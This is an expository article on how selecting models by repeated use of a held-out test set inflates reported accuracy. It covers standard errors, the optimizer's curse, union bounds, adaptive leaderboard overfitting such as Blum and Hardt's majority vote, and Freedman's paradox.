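# Choosing Models by Their Test Scores: How Reusing a Held-Out Test Set Inflates Reported Generalisation

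## Held-out data and what a test score estimates

In machine learning, developers fit a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A model that sorts photographs into categories has many adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the model's answers mostly match the labels people gave to a collection of photographs. To estimate how often the model will be right about other photographs, developers usually keep some labelled examples out of training and count how many the model gets right. These examples are called a holdout.

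The resulting score is a fair estimate only if nobody used the same holdout to pick the model. Developers usually try many designs, settings or prompts. If they compare them all on one holdout and report the best score, that score is too high on average. The bias can grow much faster when earlier scores guide later attempts.

Accuracy on the training examples is almost no evidence of accuracy on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the extreme case of a program that stores every training example and looks up its label. The program is perfect on the training data but can only guess at anything new. Early researchers in pattern recognition often made the mistake of testing on their training examples because they had so few. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, quotes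 a 1973 warning by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who called this mistake "testing on the training data". They also described a related but less obvious mistake, "training on the testing data", in which someone repeatedly refines a classifier according to its results on the same test examples.

Splitting data into training and test sets became routine in the late 1980s. Charles Wayne, who ran speech recognition research at the US defence agency DARPA, had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) build shared datasets and judged the programme by performance on them. According to a recollection in *Datasets*, researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" the field depends on: researchers can do anything they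 like with the training set, then rank the resulting models on the test set.

The textbook method splits the data into three parts. Developers fit models to the training set. They use the validation set, also called the development set, to choose among the fitted models and to settle the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the size of the step taken at each update. They use the test set for the final measurement. A developer might train forty versions of a model, keep the one with the best validation score, and run that one on the test set. Its test score is sound because the test set had no part in the choice, whereas its validation score is suspect because the developer chose it for that score. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman advise in their statistics textbook that the test set should stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

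### One model, fixed in advance

We can treat the test set as a random sample from an endless supply of similar examples, which statisticians call a distribution. The model's population accuracy, $p$, is the share of that supply it would get right. Observing $p$ would require labelling every example, which is impossible, so developers instead measure $\hat p$, the share of the $n$ test examples that the model gets right.

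If the model was already fixed when the test examples arrived, each example behaves like one flip of a biased coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $\hat p$ is the fraction of heads. Averaged over all the test sets that chance could have produced, $\hat p$ equals $p$ exactly. Any single test set will miss by a little. One flip has variance $p(1-p)$, the average of $n$ independent flips has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the miss:

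$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 90% population accuracy and a test set of 10,000 examples, this is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 10{,}000} = 0.003$, or 0.3 percentage points. Scores on test sets of this size follow a bell curve quite closely, so about 95% of them would fall within two standard errors of the truth, between 89.4% and 90.6%. (In practice the developers don't know $p$ and put the observed score in its place.)

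The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. It is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is one percentage point with 2,500 examples and half a point with 10,000. In the worst case, then, a developer needs about 10,000 examples to be 95% sure of being within one point of the true accuracy. According to *Generalization in Classification*, many popular test sets are about this size, while thousands of papers a year emphasise improvements of a point or less.

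The bell curve is an approximation. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a guarantee that holds for every $n$ and every $p$:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that the score is within 1.4 points of the population accuracy. This margin is more than twice as wide as the 0.6 points above because the bound assumes nothing about $p$. But the bound on the probability of a miss shrinks very fast as the miss gets larger. For a miss of three points on 10,000 examples, it is about three in a hundred million.

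Neither formula contains anything about the model, so a network with a billion adjustable numbers, which its developers reached by undisciplined trial and error on the training data, gets the same guarantee as a straight line. This is why the holdout is so useful. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three requirements for reading a benchmark score as an estimate of expected error: the test data must be independent of the models, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The first requirement is easy to violate, because selecting a model by its test score makes the choice of model depend on the test data.

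Suppose two models both have a population accuracy of 90%, and a developer tests both and reports the higher score. Each model's score, taken alone, averages 90%, and Hoeffding's inequality holds for each. The higher of the two scores averages more than 90%, because the developer chooses it after seeing both. The size of the excess depends on how many models are compared and how noisy their scores are. The formulas for a single fixed model don't apply to a model chosen for having the highest score.

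### Three causes of a misleading score

Choosing the model with the best test score can inflate the reported result even when nobody intends to mislead and the models barely differ. François Fleuret gives an example in his teaching notes, *Proper evaluation protocols*. He trained the same network 100 times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. The median error was 1.0%, the worst 1.3% and the best 0.82%. Someone who publishes only the best run reports almost a fifth fewer errors than the typical run, although the method is the same. With 10,000 test images, an error of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so the best run is less than two standard errors from the median. Its score alone is weak evidence that this network is better than the others.

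Contamination is a different fault, in which test examples or their answers get into the training data. Text collected from the web to train a language model may include an exam's questions and answer key, in which case the model's score on that exam partly measures recall. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) created the extreme case in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* as a check on their method. They trained models directly on the test data, and every model scored 100% on both of their image benchmarks.

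Under distribution shift, a test score can accurately estimate performance on a different population from the one of interest. In MNIST's predecessor, a set of digits from NIST, two thousand US Census Bureau employees wrote the training images and five hundred high school students wrote the test images. A recogniser that correctly reads 99% of the employees' held-out digits may well do worse on the students', even though nobody misused any data and the 99% was accurate for employees. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the images, which removed this difference between the training and test sets.

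These causes are hard to tell apart afterwards. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the problem in one line. Suppose a model has accuracy $A_S$ on the old test set $S$ and $A_{S'}$ on a new one, $S'$, and let $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ be its population accuracies on the two distributions behind them. Then, putting their formula in terms of accuracy,

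$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the gap between the old score and the true value it was meant to estimate, and selection enlarges it. The second is distribution shift. The third is ordinary sampling error on the new test set, and the formulas for a fixed model apply to it because the model predates the new examples. Only the left-hand side is observable, so with a single model, a drop of five points could come almost entirely from the first bracket or almost entirely from the second. Contamination can also enlarge the first bracket, because training on the test examples can raise $A_S$ far more than $A_D$. A disappointing result on new data therefore does not prove that anyone overused the old data.

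Keeping a test set secret helps much more against contamination than against selection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes three arrangements, in which competition organisers publish the test examples with their labels, publish only the examples and score submitted predictions, or publish nothing and run the entrants' software themselves. Even under the third and strictest, an entrant who may submit fifty models gets fifty scores and can publish the highest without ever seeing a test example.

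The organisers of the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, planned for this. They held back about three million ratings, used half of them for the running leaderboard, and decided the winner on the other half. The contest's 44,014 submissions may have come to fit the leaderboard ratings, but the leaderboard gave no direct feedback on the ratings that decided the winner.

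### How validation sets came to serve as test sets

Most research does not follow the three-part scheme, partly because of the effort to keep test labels secret. The main example is ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which much of modern computer vision developed. ImageNet (2012) announced 150,000 photographs for validation and testing in that year's competition. The organisers would release the labels for a random 50,000 as validation data and withhold the rest. After each competition, they ran an automatic server all year round that scored researchers' predictions on the images with hidden labels. But researchers had the 50,000 validation images and their labels on their own disks, and the field settled on using those for testing.

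The convention is now so firm that descriptions of ImageNet disagree about what its test set is. The sample ImageNet entry in *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed format for documenting evaluations, lists the official 100,000 images with withheld labels. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), states that ImageNet has a validation set but no test set, and that people therefore tune on the data that later supply their final score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) took every ImageNet result in its progress charts from the validation set because test-set results were not public, and added that results on the two sets did not differ significantly. When Recht and colleagues set out to recreate ImageNet's test data, they recreated the validation set because most papers had both developed and tested their models on it.

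Language research has a close parallel in GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks whose official test labels also sit on a server. Researchers commonly report results on the development split instead. Fregonara and colleagues collected cases from both fields:

- The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, measures accuracy on the validation split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. A run of ninety passes is thus a contest among ninety models.
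- The published code for the image models DeiT, BEiT and MAE prints results on the validation split under the name "test".
- The developers of the language model BERT searched exhaustively over settings and kept whichever model did best on the development set. For GLUE's smaller tasks they also restarted training several times and picked the best restart in the same way.
- The developers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported accuracy on that same split.

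BERT is the weakest of these cases, since its main GLUE results came from the official server and development sets are meant to be used for selection. RoBERTa is the clear case, because the same examples were used to pick the winner and to produce its published score. Weng (2021), in *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them*, coined the term "post-selection" for training several models and then using their holdout scores to choose which one to report, whether the holdout is called a validation set or a test set.

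How much luck can affect a test score varies widely between benchmarks. At 80% accuracy, a score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images has a standard error of 0.18 points. RTE, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, has 2,767 labelled examples across its training and development splits, of which only 277 are in the development split. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on those 277 examples is 2.8 points, about 15 times larger, so picking the best of several runs is much riskier on RTE than on ImageNet.

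A research group can easily restore the separation for its own work. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the test set and takes a new validation set of the same size from the training images, leaving 1,231,167 for training. The group's own choices then no longer depend on the images used for its final score. But a network design it takes from earlier papers may have become popular because it scored well on those same images.

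## Why the best of many test scores is too high

Suppose a developer trains $k$ models, settles on all of them before testing any, runs each one once on the same $n$ test examples and reports the highest score. No score influences what the developer trains next. The highest score is still too high on average, and the proof is short. Let $W$ be the model with the highest score and $B$ the model with the highest population accuracy, which may or may not be the same model. $W$ scored at least as well as $B$, and its population accuracy cannot be higher than $B$'s, so

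$$\hat p_W - p_W \;\ge\; \hat p_B - p_B$$

$B$ was the best model before anyone looked at the test examples, so its score is that of a fixed model and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the selection bias, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever another model can outscore $B$ by chance.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives essentially this proof for a result from decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen project is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The winner's curse in auctions arises in the same way, since the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs. The effect doesn't depend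 on training either. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that the best of several equally good prompts will look better than it is, although the language model never changes.

### How the excess grows with the number of models

The bias is largest when all the models are equally good, because then the top model leads only by chance. We can write each score as $p + \sigma Z_i$, where $p$ is the models' shared true score, $\sigma$ is the standard error, and the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one score is below $v$. The best of $k$ scores is below $v$ only if all of them are, which has probability $F(v)^k$. With 100 models, this probability is one half when $v$ is 2.46 standard errors above $p$, so the best score has an even chance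 of being at least that much too high.

A standard argument shows how the average excess depends on $k$. Let $M$ be the largest of the $k$ noise terms $\sigma Z_i$. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda E[M]} \;\le\; E\big[e^{\lambda M}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} E\big[e^{\lambda \sigma Z_i}\big] \;=\; k\,e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential curves upwards (Jensen's inequality), the second because the largest of $k$ positive terms cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $E[M] \le \ln k/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln k}/\sigma$, so

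$$E[M] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

For independent scores, this limit is also a fair approximation when $k$ is large, but it is poor for small $k$. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that for four candidates it gives 1.67 standard errors, while the exact figure is 1.03. The table lists the exact averages. Its last two columns are in percentage points and assume that every model has a population accuracy of 90%.

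| Models compared | Excess of the best score, in standard errors | $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ | Excess with $n$ = 10,000 | Excess with $n$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.75 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.97 | 3.08 |

So the best of 100 such models scores about 90.75% on 10,000 examples and about 92.4% on 1,000, even though none has a true accuracy above 90%. Testing ten times as many models raises the best score on the larger test set by only another 0.2 points, but using a test set a tenth of the size makes the excess three times as large.

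### Scores on the same examples rise and fall together

The table assumes that the scores are independent, and scores on a shared test set rarely are. If the test set happens to contain many blurred photographs, every model loses points. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two scores. We can then split the noise in each score into a part that all the models share and a part of its own:

$$\hat p_i = p + \sigma\sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

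The shared part $C$ shifts all the scores equally and averages zero, so it doesn't change which model wins and adds nothing to the expected excess. The excess comes only from the models' own noise, so it is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the example with 100 models and 10,000 test images, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the excess from 0.75 points to 0.53, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.24. The correlation has to reach 0.75 before the excess halves.

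Fleuret's 100 training runs on MNIST give a rough check. With a standard error of 0.1 points, the best of 100 independent and equally good runs should beat the typical run by 0.25 points, but his best run beat the median by 0.18. A correlation of about one half between the runs' errors would explain the difference, though a single best run is weak evidence. Hu and Tang measured shared error more directly in experiments where language models rewrote their own instructions. Errors common to all the rewrites made up 40–56% of the noise variance in their measured gains over the old instruction, enough to reduce the excess in the best score by between a quarter and a third.

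### When some models really are better

Real models also differ in quality, in which case a high score is partly earned. Suppose the population accuracies of the $k$ models are themselves spread along a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the test adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Observed scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. Writing $\kappa_k$ for the expected maximum in the second column of the table above, the winner's score leads the average by $\kappa_k\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. This lead divides in proportion to the two variances:

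$$\text{real advantage} = \frac{\kappa_k\, s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{\kappa_k\, \sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

Hu and Tang derive this split in a slightly more general form, and note that animal breeders have long used the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. For the best of 100 models, in percentage points:

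| Spread of true accuracy | Noise | Winner's lead over the average | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 0.23 | 2.27 |

In the middle row, model quality and test noise vary by the same amount. The developer picks a model that is 0.53 points better than average but reports a score that is 0.53 points too high. In the last row, the models are the same but the test set has about 1,000 examples. The winner's measured lead over the average more than doubles, but less than a tenth of that lead comes from better quality.

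Hu and Tang tested the formula on groups of four rewritten instructions. They scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items, then repeatedly split the items in two, chose the best rewrite on one part and measured it again on the other. When they chose on only 16 items, 1% to 51% of the winner's lead over its group was real, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula's prediction of this share was off by 0.064 on average. It overestimated the share where a few rewrites scored very badly, because a bell curve does not allow for such outliers.

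On public leaderboards, scores are strongly correlated and entries differ greatly in real quality. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. The snapshot had 173 entries, two of them tied for first at 79.2%. One score at that level has a standard error of 1.8 points, so if the entries were independent and equally good, the best score would be nearly 5 points too high. Xu and colleagues redrew the tasks at random many times, ranked the entries again each time, and estimated an excess of only 0.9 points. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

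Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues' estimates of the inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 points, on a benchmark with 988 tasks, to 3.86 points, on one with 50. The inflation also depends on how close the models' scores are. Two customer-service benchmarks, Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom, each had 114 tasks and the same number of models, but the estimate was 2.2 points for Retail and 0.2 for Telecom. On Retail, five of the seven models were too close to separate, while Telecom had a clear leader. The Telecom leader also scored 98%, where a score is much less noisy, so the gap between models explains only part of the difference. As a check, Xu and colleagues picked leaders on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The average discrepancy across the benchmarks was 2.38 points, and their correction reduced it to 0.73.

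### An inflated number and a wrong choice

A score can be badly inflated even though the developer chose the right model. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026): the curse lies in the optimistic estimate, and the decision itself may be perfectly sensible. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the models, picking the highest is the best anyone can do. (If one model's score comes from 200 examples and another's from 10,000, it may not be, because the noisier score deserves more scepticism.)

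As the options' true values move further apart, the risk of choosing the wrong one and the overstatement of the winner's value also shrink at different rates. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values and noise of one unit in each estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in the simulation, and the corrected overstatement is considerably larger than first reported. In the corrected figures, when true values are one unit apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winner's estimate is still 0.54 units too high on average, compared with 0.85 when the options are identical. At two units apart, the choice is right 92% of the time and the overstatement is 0.21.

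Noise in the test scores can also lead the developer to choose a worse model. In the middle row of the table above, the best of the 100 models is on average 0.75 points better than the typical one, but the chosen model is only 0.53 points better. The developer therefore loses 0.22 points of real accuracy, in addition to overstating the chosen model's accuracy by 0.53 points. A fresh test set would correct the reported figure, but would not recover the better model that the developer passed over.

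*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) addresses medical studies that measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients, which leaves too little data for a separate test set. Researchers instead use cross-validation, in which they hold out a few samples, train on the rest, test on the held-out samples, and repeat until every sample has been held out. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features. The features were random numbers unrelated to the classes, so every possible classifier had a true error of 50% and none was a better choice than another.

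"Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection" tuned two kinds of classifier by trying many settings and keeping whichever had the lowest cross-validated error. That lowest error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for support vector machines, but both were wrong half the time on 20,000 new samples. In about one dataset in five, the reported error was below 30%, which a reader could mistake for a medical discovery. An error rate from 40 coin flips has a standard error of about 8 points, so the 12.2-point gap between 37.8% and 50% for shrunken centroids is roughly what the best of ten independent settings would produce.

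Varma and Simon explain the bias with a simple calculation. If $K$ error estimates are independent and each is equally likely to be above or below the true error, the chance that the lowest is below it is $1-(1/2)^K$, which is about 97% for five settings. Repeating the whole tuning procedure inside each round of cross-validation removed nearly all of the bias.

Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that noise in the selection score also leads to worse models. They used thirteen standard datasets, most of them split into training and test data in 100 ways, and a classifier that labels new examples by their similarity to the training examples. One version of the classifier had a single adjustable scale for all the input features, and the other had a separate scale for each. The second version is equivalent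 to the first when all its scales are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse.

Cawley and Talbot tuned a simple and a flexible version of a model by cross-validation on the training data. The flexible version got the better selection score on eleven of the thirteen datasets but the higher test error on ten. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, its selection score was 13% better, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. The flexible version had fourteen adjustable settings and the simple version had two, so tuning the flexible version gave far more chances to fit accidents of the sample. In a separate experiment on artificial data, the selection score kept improving for as long as the tuning ran, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps.

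For choosing a model, a steady score matters more than an unbiased one. A score that is five points too high for every setting still ranks them correctly, but one that is right on average and varies a lot from sample to sample can lead us to pick a poor setting.

Cawley and Talbot also measured the inflation caused by a shortcut some researchers take, which is to tune their settings once on all the data and then run cross-validation with those settings fixed. The shortcut gave lower error estimates than tuning afresh in each round on all thirteen datasets, and the difference was clear on eleven, even with only two settings to tune. The largest gap was 1.19 points, on a breast cancer dataset where three properly tested classifiers were within 0.22 points of each other.

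The inflation also distorted comparisons between methods. Another common shortcut was to tune on the first five divisions of the data and use the median settings for all of them. When Cawley and Talbot applied it to one of three classifiers that were practically tied under the careful procedure, that classifier scored significantly better than the other two. When they applied it to all three, it still favoured some more than others, and helped most where the selection score was noisiest.

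### A guarantee for every model at once

The averages above depend on how correlated the models are and how much they differ, which a developer may not know. A cruder calculation avoids both. Hoeffding's inequality limits each model's chance of a miss of $t$ or more to $2e^{-2nt^2}$, so the chance that at least one of $k$ models misses by that much is at most the sum, $2ke^{-2nt^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

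$$|\hat p_i - p_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for all } k \text{ models at once}$$

For 100 models, 10,000 examples and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin is 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. It is 2.5 points for 10,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. The chosen model is one of the $k$ models, so the margin applies to its score however the developer picked it, even if the models' scores are correlated. If every model's score is within 2 points of its population accuracy, the model with the highest score has a population accuracy at most 4 points below that of the best model in the set.

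This generality makes the bound loose, since the expected excess for 100 equal and independent models was only 0.75 points. The bound also doesn't account for contamination or distribution shift. $k$ has to include every model that the developer might have reported, so someone who tests 400 models and describes 12 in a paper must use $k = 400$.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states the bound for a finite set of possible models. The most restrictive condition is that this set must be fixed before anyone sees the holdout. A developer who designs the next model after looking at earlier scores may end up with one outside the set. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from choosing the best of a batch and from testing many batches. Standard corrections handle those other two problems by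 counting the comparisons, but they assume that no candidate depends on the examples used to judge it.

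## How feedback from a test set steers later models

Developers usually test one model, look at its score and then decide what to try next. Using a holdout repeatedly in this way, so that later models depend on the scores of earlier ones, is called adaptive reuse. Each request for a score is a query. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how adaptive reuse happens in competitions, where teams refine an approach that scores well and try something else if it scores poorly. A team's next model then depends on the holdout, even if nobody on the team has seen a test example. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, because it requires the model to be fixed before the test examples are drawn.

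### Counting the models a developer might have tested

The union bound allows for any number of models, but when test scores influence which models are built, we have to count every model that could have been tested. Suppose a developer tests one model, then builds and tests a larger one if the score is above 80% and a smaller one if it isn't. The developer runs two tests, but the bound has to cover three models: the first and its two potential successors. The union bound limits the probability that at least one model on a list has a misleading score. Both successors have to be on that list because the test examples themselves determine which one the developer tests.

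If every score leads to one of two next steps, ten tests could reach 1,023 models, and thirty could reach more than a billion. This does little harm for ten tests, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of possible models. With 10,000 examples, the margin rises from 1.7 points for ten models to 2.3 for 1,023. But the number of possible models doubles with every further test, so its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of tests.

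Real scores also carry more information than a yes or no. A score on $n$ examples can take $n+1$ different values, so $k$ queries have up to $(n+1)^k$ possible sequences of answers, and each sequence could lead to a different final model. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, use this count to limit how far reuse can inflate a score. If we put it into the union bound, the margin for the final model becomes

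$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(n+1) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 100 queries that each return a full score on 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap between test score and true accuracy is 21.5 points, compared with 2.0 points for 100 models fixed in advance. If the developer learns only one yes-or-no fact from each query, the bound is 6.0 points. After 1,000 queries with full scores, it is 68 points, which is too loose to be useful.

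The calculation assumes that the developer uses a fixed rule to decide the next model based on past scores. It gives only an upper limit, and a developer who ignored the scores would stay far below it.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to turn feedback into a large false gain with almost no effort. Imagine a test set of yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are coin flips. Nothing about a question helps to predict its answer, so every model has a population accuracy of exactly 50%. The developer then does the following:

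1. Generate $k$ random labellings, each of which answers every test question by a coin flip.
2. Submit each labelling and note its score.
3. Keep the labellings that score 50% or more, and reverse every answer in the others. A labelling that scored 49.3% now scores 50.7%.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the $k$ labellings now give, and submit the result as one final labelling.

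(Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring labellings instead of reversing them. Reversing them makes use of every query and simplifies the arithmetic.)

Take 10,000 questions and 1,000 random labellings. The score of one labelling has a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or half a point. After step 3, every score is 50% plus the size of its original miss, whichever direction the miss was in. For a bell curve, the average size of a miss is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ standard errors, so the average advantage over guessing is

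$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}} \approx 0.004$$

Each labelling now has a 50.4% chance of being right on any test question. The 1,000 labellings' votes on a question are independent, so the number of correct votes averages 504, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}/2 \approx 15.8$. The majority is right when more than 500 votes are correct, and 500 is a quarter of a standard deviation below the average. About 60% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the final labelling scores about 60%.

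In general, writing $\Phi$ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value,

$$\text{expected score} \;\approx\; \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \;\approx\; \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where the second approximation holds when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The table compares the vote with simply reporting the best random labelling. In every row, the true accuracy of both is 50%.

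| Random labellings submitted | Best single labelling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

Picking the best labelling uses only one lucky result, whereas the vote adds up a little luck from all of them. The false gain therefore grows roughly with $\sqrt{\ln k}$ for picking and $\sqrt k$ for voting.

Other versions of the vote give similar results. Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring labellings, which gives about 57% with 1,000 queries. Feldman and colleagues weight each labelling's vote by its score, which in effect reverses the votes of the bad labellings and gives the luckiest ones the most influence. Their weighting would reach about 62% on this test set.

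Only the final labelling in this procedure is adaptive, meaning that it depends on earlier scores. The developer can write all 1,000 random labellings before seeing any score, so the union bound applies to them. With 95% probability, none of their scores is off by more than 2.3 points. The final labelling's score is off by ten points. For a model fixed in advance, the chance of an error that large is below one in $10^{86}$ by Hoeffding's inequality. But the final labelling is one of $2^{1000}$ that the developer might have submitted, depending on which of the random labellings needed reversing. The union bound for that many candidates allows a margin of 18.7 points, and the ten-point error is more than half of that.

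Hiding the test questions doesn't prevent this, because a program can assign random answers to questions that its author has never seen. Coarse scores don't prevent it either, because Blum and Hardt's theorem still holds when each reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, which is one percentage point for 10,000 examples. The competition website Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which would exceed that margin only with more than ten billion examples.

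Blum and Hardt also simulated a competition with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. As they submitted more labellings, the vote's leaderboard score kept improving, but on the other 8,000 labels the vote did no better than guessing.

A developer who sees the questions and exact scores can do even better by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. On a yes-or-no test set of $n$ questions, this reveals every label after about $n$ queries, so the developer can then score 100%.

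The same method works with good models in place of random guesses, which would look absurd on a real leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, applied it to four collections of language-model tests. Their random submissions were routers, programs that pass each question to one of two existing language models. After up to 32,768 submissions, they combined the routers by majority vote.

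The simulated leaderboards showed much less than a full set of scores. When a leaderboard reported only new record totals, the combined router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the four collections. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard reported the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier submission had dominated across the tasks.

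### Freedman's paradox

Ordinary data analysis can produce the same effect as the majority vote, which looks like cheating. The statistician David Freedman demonstrated this in 1983 with a simulation of linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. Freedman ran the simulation ten times, and Alexej (2017) repeated it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox*. Each dataset had 100 rows of independent random numbers for 50 candidate variables and an outcome, so the right conclusion is that none of the variables is related to the outcome.

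Alexej first fitted an equation with all 50 variables. A standard test of whether the equation explains anything gave an average p-value of 0.50. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no relationship exists, so pure noise should give an average of 0.50. He then kept only the variables with individual p-values below 0.25, fitted a new equation to the same 100 rows and ran the same test. The average p-value fell to 0.011. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the result was now typically significant, even though the data were random numbers.

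The share of the outcome's variation that the equation accounts for, known as $R^2$, is also misleading. It averaged 0.50 for the full equation and 0.31 for the reduced one, a drop that can make the screened analysis look more modest than it was. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that $R^2$ for pure noise is close to the number of variables divided by the number of rows. About a quarter of the 50 variables, or 12 or 13, should pass the screening by chance. The same number picked in advance would give an $R^2$ of about 0.125, and the screened variables gave two and a half times as much.

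The second test is wrong because it assumes the analyst chose the surviving variables before seeing the data. The screening could have ended with any of $2^{50}$ subsets, about a quadrillion, and which one it produced depended on the data. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, stress that the danger is greatest when the number of variables is close to the number of data points. Gelman and Eric Loken call the general problem the "garden of forking paths". Even when an analyst runs only one test and reports it honestly, the p-value can be wrong if different data would have led to a different test.

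Freedman's example has no holdout, but one is easy to add. Suppose a developer checks fifty features against the labels of a validation set, keeps the ones that seem predictive, combines them into a classifier and measures it on the same validation set. This is almost the majority vote, except that features replace the random labellings, and the classifier adds up their accidental agreement with the labels. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the result as many weak hypotheses that each fail validation but combine into one strong hypothesis that passes.

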